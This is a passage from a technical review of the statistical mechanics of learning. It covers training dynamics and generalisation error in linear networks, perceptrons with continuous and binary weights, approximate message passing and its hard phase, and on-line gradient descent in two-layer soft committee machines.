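∂R(t, t′)/∂t = δ(t − t′) − α ∫ K(t, s) R(s, t′) ds.

In the linear network, K depends only on R, so we can solve for R first. The covariance of the residuals follows from R, C and D, and we then find C by averaging h₀(t)h₀(t′) over ξ and the initial weights. In nonlinear models, we have to solve for R and C together.

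In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) derived the same equation from a path integral over all possible histories of the weights. The normalisation of this integral is always 1, because the training set and the initial weights determine the history. They could therefore average the integral itself over the data, rather than its logarithm, and did not need replicas.

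The response function has a direct meaning here. R(t, t′) depends only on the delay τ = t − t′, and it is the average of exp(−μτ) over the eigenvalues μ of XᵀX/d. For large d, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². Bordelon and Pehlevan run this argument in reverse and recover the known eigenvalue density from the response function. Integrating the response equation over all delays when α > 1 gives

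1 = αχ/(1 + χ), with χ = ∫ R(τ) dτ.

With a penalty, the left-hand side becomes 1 − λχ. The equation is then the first saddle-point equation of the replica calculation, so χ is the same quantity in both theories.

### Why time stays fixed as d grows

The cavity argument drops corrections that vanish as d goes to infinity at any fixed time, but these corrections may not stay small if the training time grows with d. The linear network at α = 1 shows how the order of the limits can matter. In the infinite system, the eigenvalues extend down to zero, so the student always has some directions left to learn, and with noisy labels the error grows forever. At finite d, the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/d², so the growth stops after a time of order d². Away from α = 1, there is a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and the final error is the same whichever limit is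 taken first. Nonlinear networks can have relaxation times that grow with d for other reasons, which a later section discusses along with the proofs of DMFT.

### The error during training

For the linear network, the DMFT solution takes a simple form. Along a direction with eigenvalue μ, the initial error decays as exp(−μt) while the fitted noise builds up. If the initial errors have the same variance C(0,0) in all directions, then

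E(t) = average over μ of [C(0,0) e^(−2μt) + D(1 − e^(−μt))²/μ].

The first term always falls and the second always rises. Therefore, without label noise, the generalisation error can never increase during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan also prove this, and show that it no longer holds when the input first passes through a layer of fixed random weights. The matrix that drives the error is then no longer symmetric, and the error can rise even without label noise when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples.

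With label noise, there is a best time to stop training. At α = 2 and D = 1, a student that starts from zero reaches its lowest error, 0.423, at about t = 0.63. The table compares the procedures on the same number of examples.

| Procedure (α = 2, D = 1) | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Reused examples, trained to the end without a penalty | 1.000 |
| One pass, η = 0.5 | 0.482 |
| One pass, best constant η | 0.458 |
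| One pass, best schedule | 0.453 |
| Reused examples, stopped at the best time | 0.423 |
| Best ridge penalty | 0.414 |

Reusing the data recovers most of what the single pass loses, but only with early stopping or a penalty. Without either, it does much worse than a single pass. Early stopping does slightly worse than the penalty because it has only one number, the time, to balance signal against noise in all directions. The ridge penalty λ = D balances them optimally in every direction.

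### The final error and its dependence on the starting weights

Li and Goldenfeld use α for d/n. In terms of n/d, their final total errors without a penalty are

D/(1 − 1/α) for α > 1,

(1 − α)C(0,0) + D/(1 − α) for α < 1.

C(0,0) is the variance of the starting weights plus that of the teacher's weights. The term (1 − α)C(0,0) is the initial error that the student keeps in the directions absent from its training inputs, which are a fraction 1 − α of all directions. At α = 0.5 and D = 1, the final total error is 2.5 from a zero start and 3 from random weights of variance 1. The response function falls to 1 − α at long delays instead of zero, because a perturbation to the weights never decays in the directions absent from the training inputs.

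To check the theory, Li and Goldenfeld trained linear networks on 1,000 examples and varied the number of weights, with D = 1 and teacher weights of variance 1. They used a random half of the examples at each step, with a learning rate of 0.1, and averaged the results over ten runs. The measured training and generalisation errors followed the DMFT curves in the first 200 steps and at the end of much longer training.

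Their equations treat random selection in the limit of small steps, where its only effect is to multiply the gradient of the loss by γ, the probability of including an example. Without a penalty, this just slows training down. With a penalty, it changes the final error. Since γ multiplies the loss but not the penalty, the student converges to the ridge solution with penalty λ/γ, and their formula for the final error is the replica formula with that penalty. They attribute the change to noise that lets SGD leave sharp minima for flatter ones, but that can't be right for this model, because its loss is quadratic and so has one minimum and the same curvature everywhere. Whether random selection helps depends on λ. At α = 2 and D = 1, using half the examples per step lowers the excess error from 0.46 to 0.41 if λ = 0.5, but raises it from 0.41 to 0.46 if λ = 1.

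### Double descent

Networks often show double descent, in which the test error falls as the network grows with its training set fixed, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit every example, and then falls again. The linear model has the peak and the second descent. Li and Goldenfeld point out that it lacks the first descent, because the student always has the same form as the teacher and is never too simple for the task. The table gives the final errors for 1,000 examples, D = 1 and a start from zero.

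| Weights d | α = n/d | Training error | Total generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,100 | 0.91 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.0 |

The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs vary very little. The final noise contribution along such a direction is D/μ, and near α = 1 the smallest nonzero μ is close to zero. To fit the noise in the labels, the student must change its weights greatly along these directions, which causes large errors on new inputs because they vary equally in all directions. When d is much larger than n, the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again, and fitting the noise takes only small weight changes.

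Bordelon and Pehlevan separate the error into bias and variance. Averaging the weights of students trained on many independent data sets removes the variance and leaves the bias. At α = 0.9 and D = 1, the excess error from a zero start is 9.1, of which the bias contributes only 0.01. In the DMFT equation, this averaging removes the random force ξ but leaves the memory term unchanged, so the random force causes the peak.

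Their transition at α = 1 is an old result. Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, solved the training dynamics of a linear student and found that learning slows down near this point, with a relaxation time proportional to (1 − √α)^(−2). Exactly at α = 1 and without noise, the error decays only as 1/√t. Li and Goldenfeld add the case with label noise, where the total error at the threshold grows as about 0.66·D√(γt). Close to the threshold, the error curves for different α coincide when time is multiplied by (1 − 1/α)² and the error by |1 − 1/α|. Simulations with 10,000 examples confirmed this scaling.

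The divergence therefore occurs only with unlimited training time, and a small penalty also removes it. At α = 1 and D = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.01 limits the excess error to 4.6, and the best penalty, λ = 1, reduces it to 0.62. The peak comes more from fitting without regularisation than from the ratio of weights to examples.

Li and Goldenfeld attribute the good generalisation of very large networks to the permanent memory of the starting weights, which confines training to a limited region. Their formula supports only part of this explanation. The noise term D/(1 − α) shrinks as d grows, but the memory term (1 − α)C(0,0) increases the error. With D = 1, the second descent only brings the total error back towards 2, the error of a student that always outputs zero. With D = 0.1, the best student with more weights than examples does better than zero output, with a total error of 0.63 compared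 with 1.1, but a student with half as many weights as examples reaches 0.2. The teacher also grows with the student in this model, so students of different sizes learn different tasks, whereas in the usual experiment a larger network learns the same data.

### The fluctuation–dissipation relation

In thermal equilibrium, the way a system fluctuates by itself determines how it responds to a push. For a temperature T, the fluctuation–dissipation relation says that for positive delays

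R(τ) = −(1/T) dC(τ)/dτ,

where C(τ) is now the correlation of the fluctuations around the mean. A single weight with Langevin noise and a quadratic loss of curvature μ illustrates it. The fluctuations have the correlation (T/μ)e^(−μτ), a push decays as e^(−μτ), and the two satisfy the relation. Physicists use it as a test, because a system that violates it is not in equilibrium.

Li and Goldenfeld report that the linear network passes the test for α > 1, with an effective temperature of C(0,0)/2, and fails it for α < 1, where the response never decays to zero. They liken the failure to a metal becoming a superconductor, in which a current persists without a voltage. They describe double descent as a transition from equilibrium to non-equilibrium training.

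The claim about α > 1 relies on the correlation function depending only on the delay between two times, which is not true of this training process. The small-step dynamics has no thermal noise, and the student comes to rest at the minimum. For noise-free labels, Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the correlation depends on the sum of the two times, C(t, t′) = R(t + t′), so it decays to zero as training proceeds. After long training nothing fluctuates, and the temperature in the relation must be zero. A temperature of C(0,0)/2 describes the spread of the initial errors, which no longer affect the student by then.

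The distinction is better justified when training includes real thermal noise. In Langevin training with α > 1, the loss confines the weights in every direction, so a Gibbs distribution exists, and the fluctuation–dissipation relation holds once the student reaches it. With α < 1 and no penalty, the weights are unconfined in a fraction 1 − α of the directions and undergo Brownian motion there. Their correlation function in these directions grows as 2T times the earlier of the two times, while the response to a push stays at 1. The two-time form of the relation, T·R(t, t′) = ∂C(t, t′)/∂t′, would then require T = 2T, so it fails. This failure does mark the overparameterised phase, as Li and Goldenfeld concluded. Any positive penalty confines the weights again and restores the relation, even for α < 1.

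### Large steps on a small training set

The DMFT equation above assumes very small steps, and the one-pass equation assumes unlimited examples. Sollich and Barber, in *Online learning from finite training sets*, dropped both assumptions in the mid-1990s. Their linear student repeatedly draws a random example from a fixed set and takes a step of finite size η. As the first section showed, reusing examples introduces an infinite series of quantities beyond the overlaps. Sollich and Barber encoded these in two generating functions, whose derivatives are the individual quantities, and derived a closed system of partial differential equations for them.

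For large α, and with the total-squares convention used here, their final excess error without a penalty becomes

D[1/α + η/(2 − η)].

The 1/α part comes from the finite training set and agrees with the least-squares error D/(α − 1) for large α. The other part is the final error of the one-pass student, and when α is large it contributes most of the error even at a moderate learning rate. The learning rate matters much less with few examples. At D = 0.1, raising η from nearly zero to 1 increased the final error by less than 6% at α = 0.5, by at most 13% at α = 1, and by around 50% at α = 2. For α < 1 and no penalty it had no effect, because a student that fits every example perfectly receives no further updates, whatever the learning rate.

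Sollich and Barber also chose the best η for a given training time. After only ten updates per weight, the error was almost as low as the optimum for unlimited time, and using one example per step gave a barely higher error than using the whole training set. SGD noise therefore adds little error in this model if the learning rate suits the amount of training. Simulations with just 50 weights agreed with their theoretical curves.

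### Comparison with equilibrium

For α > 1 the two theories give the same final errors. The dynamical result D/(1 − 1/α) is the total error D + D/(α − 1) of the replica calculation, and the training errors agree too. With a penalty the agreement extends to every α. An older route to the final error makes the connection explicit: *Learning in Large Linear Perceptrons* uses a formula that it credits to Krogh and Hertz and that contains only χ, its derivative with respect to λ, λ itself and the noise variance. In the present convention it reads

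E = Dχ + λ(D − λ) dχ/dλ.

At λ = D the second term vanishes, leaving the Bayes-optimal error E = Dχ.

Below α = 1, the replica calculation with a vanishing penalty gives an excess error of 1 − α + Dα/(1 − α). Gradient descent converges to this error only if the weights start at zero. Initial weights of variance v add (1 − α)v to the error, a term absent from the replica result.

A different equilibrium calculation does account for the initialisation of a linear network, by including it in the reference distribution P₀. Here P₀ is a Gaussian with variance v, which stays fixed as the temperature goes to zero. The data then determine the weights along the directions present in the training set, and the weights along the other directions keep the distribution P₀. Gradient descent from initial weights drawn from P₀ produces exactly this distribution of students. Without label noise and with v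 = 1, such a student is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior, so its excess error of 2(1 − α) is twice that of the posterior average, 1 − α.

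## The perceptron: learning from a stored set and from examples seen once

Suppose each label is only the sign of the teacher's output. Teacher and student are both perceptrons, the lengths of their weight vectors no longer matter, and each label carries at most one bit of information. For the linear network with noisy labels, one well-tuned pass was nearly as good as the best use of a stored set once examples were plentiful, but for the noiseless perceptron even the best one-pass rule needs twice as many examples to reach the same error. With poorer one-pass rules, the error falls as a smaller power of the number of examples. If the weights can only be ±1, there is a range of α in which the data determine the teacher but no efficient algorithm is known to find it.

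### From overlap to error

Scale both weight vectors to length √d, and let a = w·x/√d and b = u·x/√d be the pre-activations of student and teacher on a new input. These have variance 1 and covariance R. If θ is the angle between the weight vectors, the wedge argument from the first section gives an error of

ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

When the angle θ between student and teacher is small, R ≈ 1 − θ²/2, so the overlap falls only slightly below 1. A student with R = 0.999 still mislabels 1.4% of new inputs.

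Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, reviews a limit, due to Seung and colleagues, in which the equilibrium theory needs no replicas. Let the temperature 1/β go to infinity and the number of examples grow with it, so that A = αβ stays fixed. With so many examples, the training error of each student is close to its generalisation error. The typical overlap then minimises

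g(R) = A·arccos(R)/π − s(R),

where s(R) is the entropy, the logarithm (per weight) of the share of weight vectors with overlap R. For continuous weights, s = ½ ln(1 − R²) = ln sin θ. At small angles we have to minimise Aθ/π − ln θ, which gives θ = π/A and an error of 1/A.

The error is inversely proportional to the number of examples because the loss at a small angle θ is proportional to θ. With a squared loss and real-valued labels, the loss is proportional to θ², and the same balance gives an angle that shrinks only as 1/√α. At lower temperatures, the perceptron's error decays with the same exponent but a different constant.

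### Three students from one stored set

The students that label all n examples correctly form the version space. Gibbs learning picks one of them at random. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, this is a draw from the Bayesian posterior, so replica symmetry holds and the overlap q between two such students equals their overlap R with the teacher. (The instability of error-counting losses described earlier arises when all copies converge to a single student, whereas here they stay spread over the version space.) The saddle-point equation is

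1/(1 − q) = 1 + αJ(q),

J(q) = [1/(π√(1 − q))] ∫ Dt exp(−qt²/2)/H(√q·t),

where Dt is the standard Gaussian measure and H(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

The equation has the same form as 1/E = 1 + α/(D + E) for the best ridge penalty. The left side is the inverse variance of a teacher weight given the data, and J(q) is the examples' contribution per unit of α. This contribution levels off at 1/D for the noisy linear teacher but keeps growing as 0.72/√(1 − q) for the perceptron. Only a fraction of order √(1 − q) of the inputs lies close enough to the boundary for the label to be in doubt, but each of those labels locates the boundary with a variance of order 1 − q, so their total contribution is of order 1/√(1 − q).

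Solving for large α gives √(1 − q) ≈ 1.39/α. A Gibbs student is at the angle √(2(1 − q)) from the teacher, so its error is about 0.625/α.

The Bayes-optimal prediction is the majority vote of many Gibbs students. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, note that for sign outputs a single perceptron with the students' average weights predicts equally well. The average of many weight vectors with length √d and mutual overlap q has squared length qd, and its scalar product with the teacher is also qd. The cosine of its angle with the teacher is therefore q/√q = √q, and the error is √(1 − q)/π = 0.442/α, which is lower than the Gibbs error by a factor of √2. The factor also approaches √2 when the labels are noisy, according to *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*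 (1991).

Support vector machines use a third student, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. In *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon list its error as 0.5005/α, alongside 0.625/α and 0.442/α for the other two. For small angles, their saddle-point equations give κ³Φ(κ) = (1 − κ²)φ(κ), where κ is the ratio of the margin to θ, and Φ and φ are the Gaussian distribution function and density. The solution, κ = 0.639, gives the same error.

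Buhot and colleagues found that the Bayes-optimal student lies close to the boundary of the version space, although one might expect the student furthest from the boundary to generalise best. They derived a loss whose minimum is this student and minimised it by gradient descent. The measured errors, extrapolated to infinite d, agreed with the theory.

These were replica results from the 1990s. Barbier and colleagues later proved the formula for the Bayes-optimal error. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) then proved the formula for convex losses with a ridge penalty. The proof compares the training problem with a simpler random problem that has the same minimum, and the resulting equations are equivalent to the replica ones. Simulations with d = 1,000 matched the theory.

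Aubin and colleagues also solved the equations for losses used in practice. Logistic regression with the best penalty comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, and the hinge loss of support vector machines comes nearly as close, but ridge regression on the ±1 labels never does. The standard bounds from Rademacher complexity and margins predict that the error for this problem decays only as 1/√α, so they get both the exponent and the constant wrong.

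### One pass over fresh examples

In one-pass training, each example changes the weights by

Δw = (η/√d) F y x,

where y = ±1 is the label and F depends on the student's pre-activation and on y. As before, t is the number of examples divided by d. Mace and Coolen, in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, derive closed equations for the length of w and its angle with the teacher, and solve them for several choices of F.

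The Hebb rule sets F = 1, so the student simply adds up all its inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each example contributes an average of √(2/π) along the teacher's direction, because that is the mean of |b|. The contributions at right angles are random and add up like a random walk. Starting from zero, the part along the teacher is proportional to t√(2/π) and the perpendicular part to √t, so

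tan θ = √(π/(2t)), and ε ≈ 1/√(2πt) for large t.

A better learning-rate schedule would not improve this law. Storing the examples would not help either, since the sum is the same in any order.

The classical perceptron rule sets F = 1 if the student's answer is wrong and F = 0 otherwise. It seems more sensible to learn only from mistakes, but at a constant learning rate the error falls more slowly:

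ε ≈ (2/3)^(1/3)/(π t^(1/3)) ≈ 0.278/t^(1/3).

The reason is the step size. For small angles,

dθ/dt = −kθ/√(2π) + k²/(2π), with k = η√d/|w|.

The first term is the correction and the second is the noise that the steps add. θ can keep falling only if k shrinks with it. Under the Hebb rule, k shrinks quickly because |w| grows in proportion to t. The perceptron rule makes fewer updates as it improves, so |w| grows slowly and the two terms nearly cancel at k ≈ √(2π)θ. This leaves dθ/dt = −θ⁴/2, which gives the exponent 1/3.

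The remedy is to lower the learning rate so that k is half the value at which the terms cancel. Then dθ/dt = −θ²/4, and the error is 4/(πt). The rule that was slowest at a constant rate is now one of the fastest. The AdaTron rule's error also falls as 1/t, but with a constant learning rate. This rule too updates only after mistakes, but by an amount proportional to the student's pre-activation, so a confident wrong answer causes a large change. Its error is 3/(η(3 − η)t), which is lowest, at 4/(3t), when η = 3/2. Simulations of all three rules with d = 1,000 and constant rates agreed closely with the theory.

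The best possible F lowers the error as fast as possible at each moment. As with the linear student, this strategy is optimal because F can be scaled to the current length of w. The best update is proportional to the expected value of b − Ra, the part of the teacher's pre-activation b that the student's own pre-activation a does not explain. The student can't observe b, but it can calculate this expected value given a and the label. Early in training, this rule is nearly the Hebb rule with a large learning rate. Late in training, it makes little change after most correct answers and resembles the AdaTron rule with η = 1. Mace and Coolen obtain an error of 0.883/t for this rule.

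The last column of the table applies each large-α law to find how many examples per weight bring the error down to 1%.

| Student | Use of examples | Error for large α | Examples per weight for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | stored | 0.442/α | 44 |
| Maximum margin | stored | 0.5005/α | 50 |
| Gibbs | stored | 0.625/α | 63 |
| Optimal online rule | one pass | 0.883/α | 88 |
| Perceptron rule, best schedule | one pass | 1.27/α | 127 |
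| AdaTron, best constant rate | one pass | 1.33/α | 133 |
| Hebb rule | one pass | 0.399/α^(1/2) | 1,600 |
| Perceptron rule, constant rate | one pass | 0.278/α^(1/3) | 21,500 |

### Why the best single pass needs twice as many examples

Before rounding, the constant 0.883 is exactly twice the Bayes-optimal constant. Both contain the same integral, and the factor of two follows from the function J(q).

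With a stored set, 1/(1 − q) = 1 + αJ(q), so all α examples count at the value J has at the end of training. A one-pass student has to process each example when it arrives. Manoel, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Bayesian inference*, analysed a Bayesian learner that receives the data in small batches and keeps only a mean and a variance for each weight between batches. The inverse variances add up from batch to batch. If the batches shrink to single examples, this becomes

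d/dα [1/(1 − q)] = J(q).

When the student sees each example only once, that example contributes the value J had at that moment. With J = 0.72/√(1 − q), the solution for large α is √(1 − q) = 2.77/α, compared with 1.39/α for the stored set. √(1 − q) still falls as 1/α because J grows as the student improves, but the coefficient is larger because the early examples contributed while J was small.

A learner with unlimited memory could avoid this loss in a single pass. Each label rules out the possible teachers on one side of a plane. The exact posterior retains all of these constraints, whereas d means and variances capture them only approximately. The linear student could avoid the loss with limited memory because recursive least squares stores the whole posterior in one d × d matrix. The perceptron's posterior is not Gaussian, so no such matrix describes it exactly.

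The factor of two depends on the sharp threshold. For a linear teacher with label noise, J levels off, so early and late examples end up counting almost equally, and one pass therefore gave the same error as a stored set to leading order. *Online versus Off-line Learning from Random Examples* (Opper, 1996) shows more generally that, for smooth rules with random labels, an online method that repeatedly approximates the posterior by a Gaussian has the same asymptotic error as the best batch algorithms.

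### Binary weights: a jump to perfect generalisation

If the weights of teacher and student are restricted to ±1, the teacher contains only d bits of information, so a finite number of examples per weight can determine it completely. Each label supplies at most one bit, so this takes at least one example per weight (α ≥ 1).

The high-temperature formula already has the main effect. The cost A·arccos(R)/π stays the same, but the entropy is now that of choosing which weights agree with the teacher:

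s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = (1 + R)/2.

Here the entropy goes to zero as R approaches 1. For continuous weights it went to minus infinity, which kept the typical student away from the teacher. Near R = 1, a few wrong weights add a penalty proportional to √(1 − p), which exceeds the entropy they add, about (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p)). Perfect generalisation is therefore a local minimum of g for every A > 0.

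When A is small, there is a second, deeper minimum at a lower overlap. At A ≈ 1.70 the two minima are equally deep, and the equilibrium overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1 while the error drops from 30% to zero. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares this jump to a first-order phase transition in a solid. The minimum at lower overlap remains a local minimum until A ≈ 2.08.

At zero temperature we need the replica formula. The prior changes only one of the two saddle-point equations, which are now

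r = αJ(q) and q = E tanh(r + √r z),

with z a standard Gaussian variable. The number of students that fit all the labels is typically exp(d·S), where

S = ln 2 + E ln cosh(r + √r z) − r(1 + q)/2 − αℓ(q).

Here ℓ(q) is the remaining uncertainty about the next label, which falls from ln 2 at q = 0 to zero at q = 1. S starts at ln 2 without data and reaches zero at α ≈ 1.245, where q ≈ 0.69. Beyond this point the solution would imply fewer than one student, so only the teacher is left. At this transition, a Gibbs student's error drops from about 26% to zero, and the Bayes-optimal error drops from about 19% to zero. The labels up to the transition supply an average of 0.80 bits each.

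Physicists had derived this result with the replica method by 1990. The proof by Barbier and colleagues also covers this case. They give the threshold as 1.249, while the older literature usually has 1.245, in agreement with the numbers above. With three classes instead of two, the teacher has two independent binary weight vectors, and *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) places the jump at about 2.45, roughly twice as high.

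### Approximate message passing

The transition concerns what the data determine. To find the teacher one could test all 2^d weight vectors, but that is hopeless beyond a few dozen weights. Approximate message passing (AMP) is an efficient algorithm that tries to calculate the posterior mean of each weight. It keeps an estimated mean and variance for every weight and repeats four steps:

1. Predict the pre-activation on each training example from the current means, and subtract the part that this example itself caused in the previous round.
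2. Compare the prediction with the label and calculate how far the pre-activation should move.
3. Add up these corrections over all examples. This gives a noisy measurement of each weight.
4. Combine the measurement with the prior. For ±1 weights, the new mean is the hyperbolic tangent of the scaled measurement.

The subtraction in the first step does the same job as the memory term in DMFT: it removes the bias that comes from reusing an example. As a result, two numbers are enough to follow the algorithm for large d. If q is the current overlap, the next one is

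q_new = E tanh(r + √r z), with r = αJ(q).

The fixed points of this recursion, called state evolution, are solutions of the saddle-point equations from the replica calculation, so AMP can only converge to one of those solutions. If AMP starts with no information about the teacher, q rises until it reaches the solution with the smallest q.

For Gaussian weights, the second equation becomes q = r/(1 + r) and has only one solution. AMP then attains the Bayes-optimal error at every α, so an efficient algorithm can achieve the learning curve of 0.442/α. For ±1 weights, the solution with imperfect overlap persists up to α ≈ 1.493, although the teacher is the only student consistent with the examples above α ≈ 1.25. Between these two values, AMP converges to the imperfect solution, and its error on new inputs falls from 19% to 11% as α increases. Above 1.493, AMP finds the teacher.

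The obstacle does not rule out learning in a single pass. Manoel and colleagues found that their batch version of AMP eventually reaches zero error on the ±1 perceptron. In the limit of single examples, the same reasoning as for continuous weights gives dr/dα = J(q), so r keeps growing because each new example adds information. Integrating this equation shows that generalisation becomes perfect at a little over four examples per weight, about three times as many as AMP needs with a stored set.

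### Metastable states and the hard phase

Between 1.25 and 1.49, the imperfect solution is metastable. The teacher is the better state, but small changes to the weights don't improve a student in the poorer one. To reach the teacher, the student would have to flip a finite fraction of its weights in the right combination. If the free-energy barrier is proportional to d, a random search needs time exponential in d to cross it.

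Barbier and colleagues call this interval a hard phase, which they define as a range of parameters in which AMP has a strictly higher error than the Bayes-optimal predictor. They point out that the 1990s literature contained most of the necessary results but not this interpretation. One early paper located the end of the imperfect solution at α = 1.493 without giving it any algorithmic meaning. Another argued that metastable states exist up to at least α ≈ 1.628, and speculated that algorithms based on Gibbs sampling would not generalise perfectly below that value.

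The evidence that the problem is hard is strongest for AMP. State evolution is a theorem, so AMP provably fails from an uninformed start for any fixed number of iterations. For Gibbs sampling and similar local searches, the argument from metastable states is plausible but heuristic. In experiments by Barbier and colleagues, logistic regression with a carefully tuned penalty also failed to find the ±1 teacher, though it did not use the fact that the weights are binary. These results do not rule out some other polynomial-time algorithm, but Barbier and colleagues knew of none and were inclined to conjecture that none exists.

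*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that must output a ±1 vector fitting every label: reinforced belief propagation, reinforced max-sum, and two simpler rules called SBPI and CP+R. Their difficult window starts at α ≈ 1.0, before the hard phase, because their task differs from AMP's. AMP outputs average weights, which need not be ±1, so it can predict optimally at α = 1.1 without producing a valid student.

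A hard phase can be wider for other output rules. Barbier and colleagues considered a teacher that outputs +1 when the absolute value of its pre-activation exceeds a threshold, which they chose so that both labels are equally common. Each label then provides one full bit of information, and the optimal error jumps from chance level to zero at α = 1, the lowest value possible by a counting argument. AMP reaches zero error only above α ≈ 1.566. A standard neural network with two hidden layers learned this rule only approximately, even with considerably more examples.

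Lattice reduction is known to overcome this kind of hardness in some problems, but not in the perceptron. Suppose a teacher with ±1 weights output its exact pre-activation rather than the sign. For generic real inputs, no two ±1 vectors give the same sum, so one example would determine all the weights. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, which looks for short vectors in a lattice, can recover them in polynomial time if the numbers are given to a precision of order d² bits, whereas AMP needs a number of examples proportional to d. The method relies on an exact equation between the weights and the output, and even slight noise makes it fail. A sign label gives only an inequality, so the method does not apply even when the labels are noiseless, and no known variant finds the ±1 perceptron's teacher inside the hard phase.

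## Two-layer networks with few hidden units

A perceptron with ±1 weights jumps to perfect generalisation because its weights are discrete. A network with a hidden layer can make a similar jump with continuous weights because its output stays the same when two hidden units are swapped. A student whose units are all alike must break this symmetry before each unit can match a different teacher unit. The symmetry causes a long plateau in the error during one-pass training and a sudden transition at a critical number of examples in equilibrium.

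Both calculations use the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output weights are fixed and equal. A student with k hidden units outputs Σ g(a_i), where a_i = w_i·x/√d is the pre-activation of unit i. The teacher has m hidden units with pre-activations b_j = u_j·x/√d, and the label is y = Σ g(b_j) + σζ. The activation function is g(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped curve close to the hyperbolic tangent. It is used because its Gaussian averages have closed forms. The teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and have length √d. In this section ε is half the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output, with the factor ½ included as in most papers on the model.

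### The Saad–Solla equations

On a new example the student misses the label by e = y − Σ g(a_i). A gradient step on ½e² changes the weights of unit i as follows:

w_i ← w_i + (η/√d) g′(a_i) e x.

Two sets of overlaps describe the network: R_ij = w_i·u_j/d between student unit i and teacher unit j, and Q_il = w_i·w_l/d between student units i and l. To find how they change, take the scalar product of the updated vector with u_j, or with another updated student vector, and average over the new example. With t again the number of examples divided by d, this gives the equations that Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used to analyse the whole course of training:

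dR_ij/dt = η⟨g′(a_i) e b_j⟩,

dQ_il/dt = η⟨g′(a_i) e a_l⟩ + η⟨g′(a_l) e a_i⟩ + η²⟨g′(a_i) g′(a_l) e²⟩.

The terms proportional to η give the average effect of following the gradient. In e, the teacher's outputs pull a student unit towards the teacher units. The student's own outputs have a minus sign, so they push the unit away from directions that other student units already cover. The label noise has mean zero and is independent of the inputs, so it drops out of these terms.

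The η² term comes from multiplying one step by another and, as in the linear network, is of the same order in d as the other terms. It lengthens the weight vectors whether or not the step was in a useful direction. Label noise contributes η²σ²⟨g′(a_i)g′(a_l)⟩ to this term. In the simulations in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), the amount of label noise made no visible difference until the student left the plateau.

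As always in one-pass training, the right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps, so the system is closed. Three student units and three teacher units give 15 coupled equations. The error is

ε = (1/π)[Σ arcsin(Q_il/√((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_ll))) + m·π/6 − 2 Σ arcsin(R_ij/√(2(1+Q_ii)))],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of student units and the second over all pairs of a student and a teacher unit. Other activation functions need other averages. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, obtained them for ReLU units, which output max(0, z), at any learning rate.

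### A run with three hidden units

Saad and Solla integrated the equations for k = m = 3 without label noise, at η = 0.1. Initially, the squared lengths Q_ii were random numbers between 0 and 0.5, and all other overlaps were below 10⁻¹².

The error first drops quickly to about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. While the student's weights are small, its units are nearly linear and g′(a_i) is about the same for all of them. Each example therefore changes every hidden unit's weights by nearly the same vector, and the student learns much as a single linear unit would. The equations for small weights give this phase a time constant of π/(2kη), or about 5 in units of t. The drop is this large because the erf function is close to linear, and the best linear approximation to the teacher accounts for 95.5% of the variance of its output.

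Then the error stays almost constant. All student units now have the same overlap with all teacher units, and each student vector is the same multiple of the sum of the teacher's vectors. For small η and k = m, Saad and Solla found this fixed point exactly:

Q_il = 1/(2k − 1) for all i and l, and R_ij = 1/√(k(2k − 1)) for all i and j.

The table evaluates their formulas. Its last column is the time constant of the escape from the plateau, explained below.

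| Hidden units | Error with zero output | Plateau error | Overlap R on the plateau | Escape time constant × η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.0116 | 0.408 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.0203 | 0.258 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 1.667 | 0.0745 | 0.073 | 65.9 |

At a finite learning rate, the plateau error is somewhat higher. The η² term keeps adding random components to the student vectors outside the space that the teacher's vectors span, which makes the student vectors longer than they would be at the fixed point. With three units, an excess squared length of 0.01 raises the plateau error from 0.020 to 0.028.

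The fixed point is unstable. Suppose each student unit i has a slightly larger overlap with teacher unit i than with the other teacher units. In the linearised equations, this difference grows exponentially. The plateau still looks flat as the symmetry starts to break, because the gradient of ε vanishes at the fixed point and the error therefore falls only quadratically in the difference.

Finally, the student units specialise. Each one aligns with a single teacher unit, its overlaps with the other teacher units fall to zero, and the error decays exponentially to zero. The three student units can pair up with the teacher's in six equally good ways, and the small initial differences decide which pairing occurs. The student reaches zero error only if the learning rate stays below a maximum. Saad and Solla's expression for this maximum, valid to first order in 1/k, simplifies to √3π/k, or about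 1.8 for three units.

Saad and Solla dropped the terms quadratic in the learning rate and still found that the difference between units grows. Those terms therefore can't be the whole explanation for specialisation, although Goldt and colleagues attribute it to them.

### How long the plateau lasts

Near the fixed point, a difference r₀ between the overlaps grows as r₀ exp(ηt/τ), with

τ = (π/2k)(2k − 1)^(1/2)(2k + 1)^(3/2),

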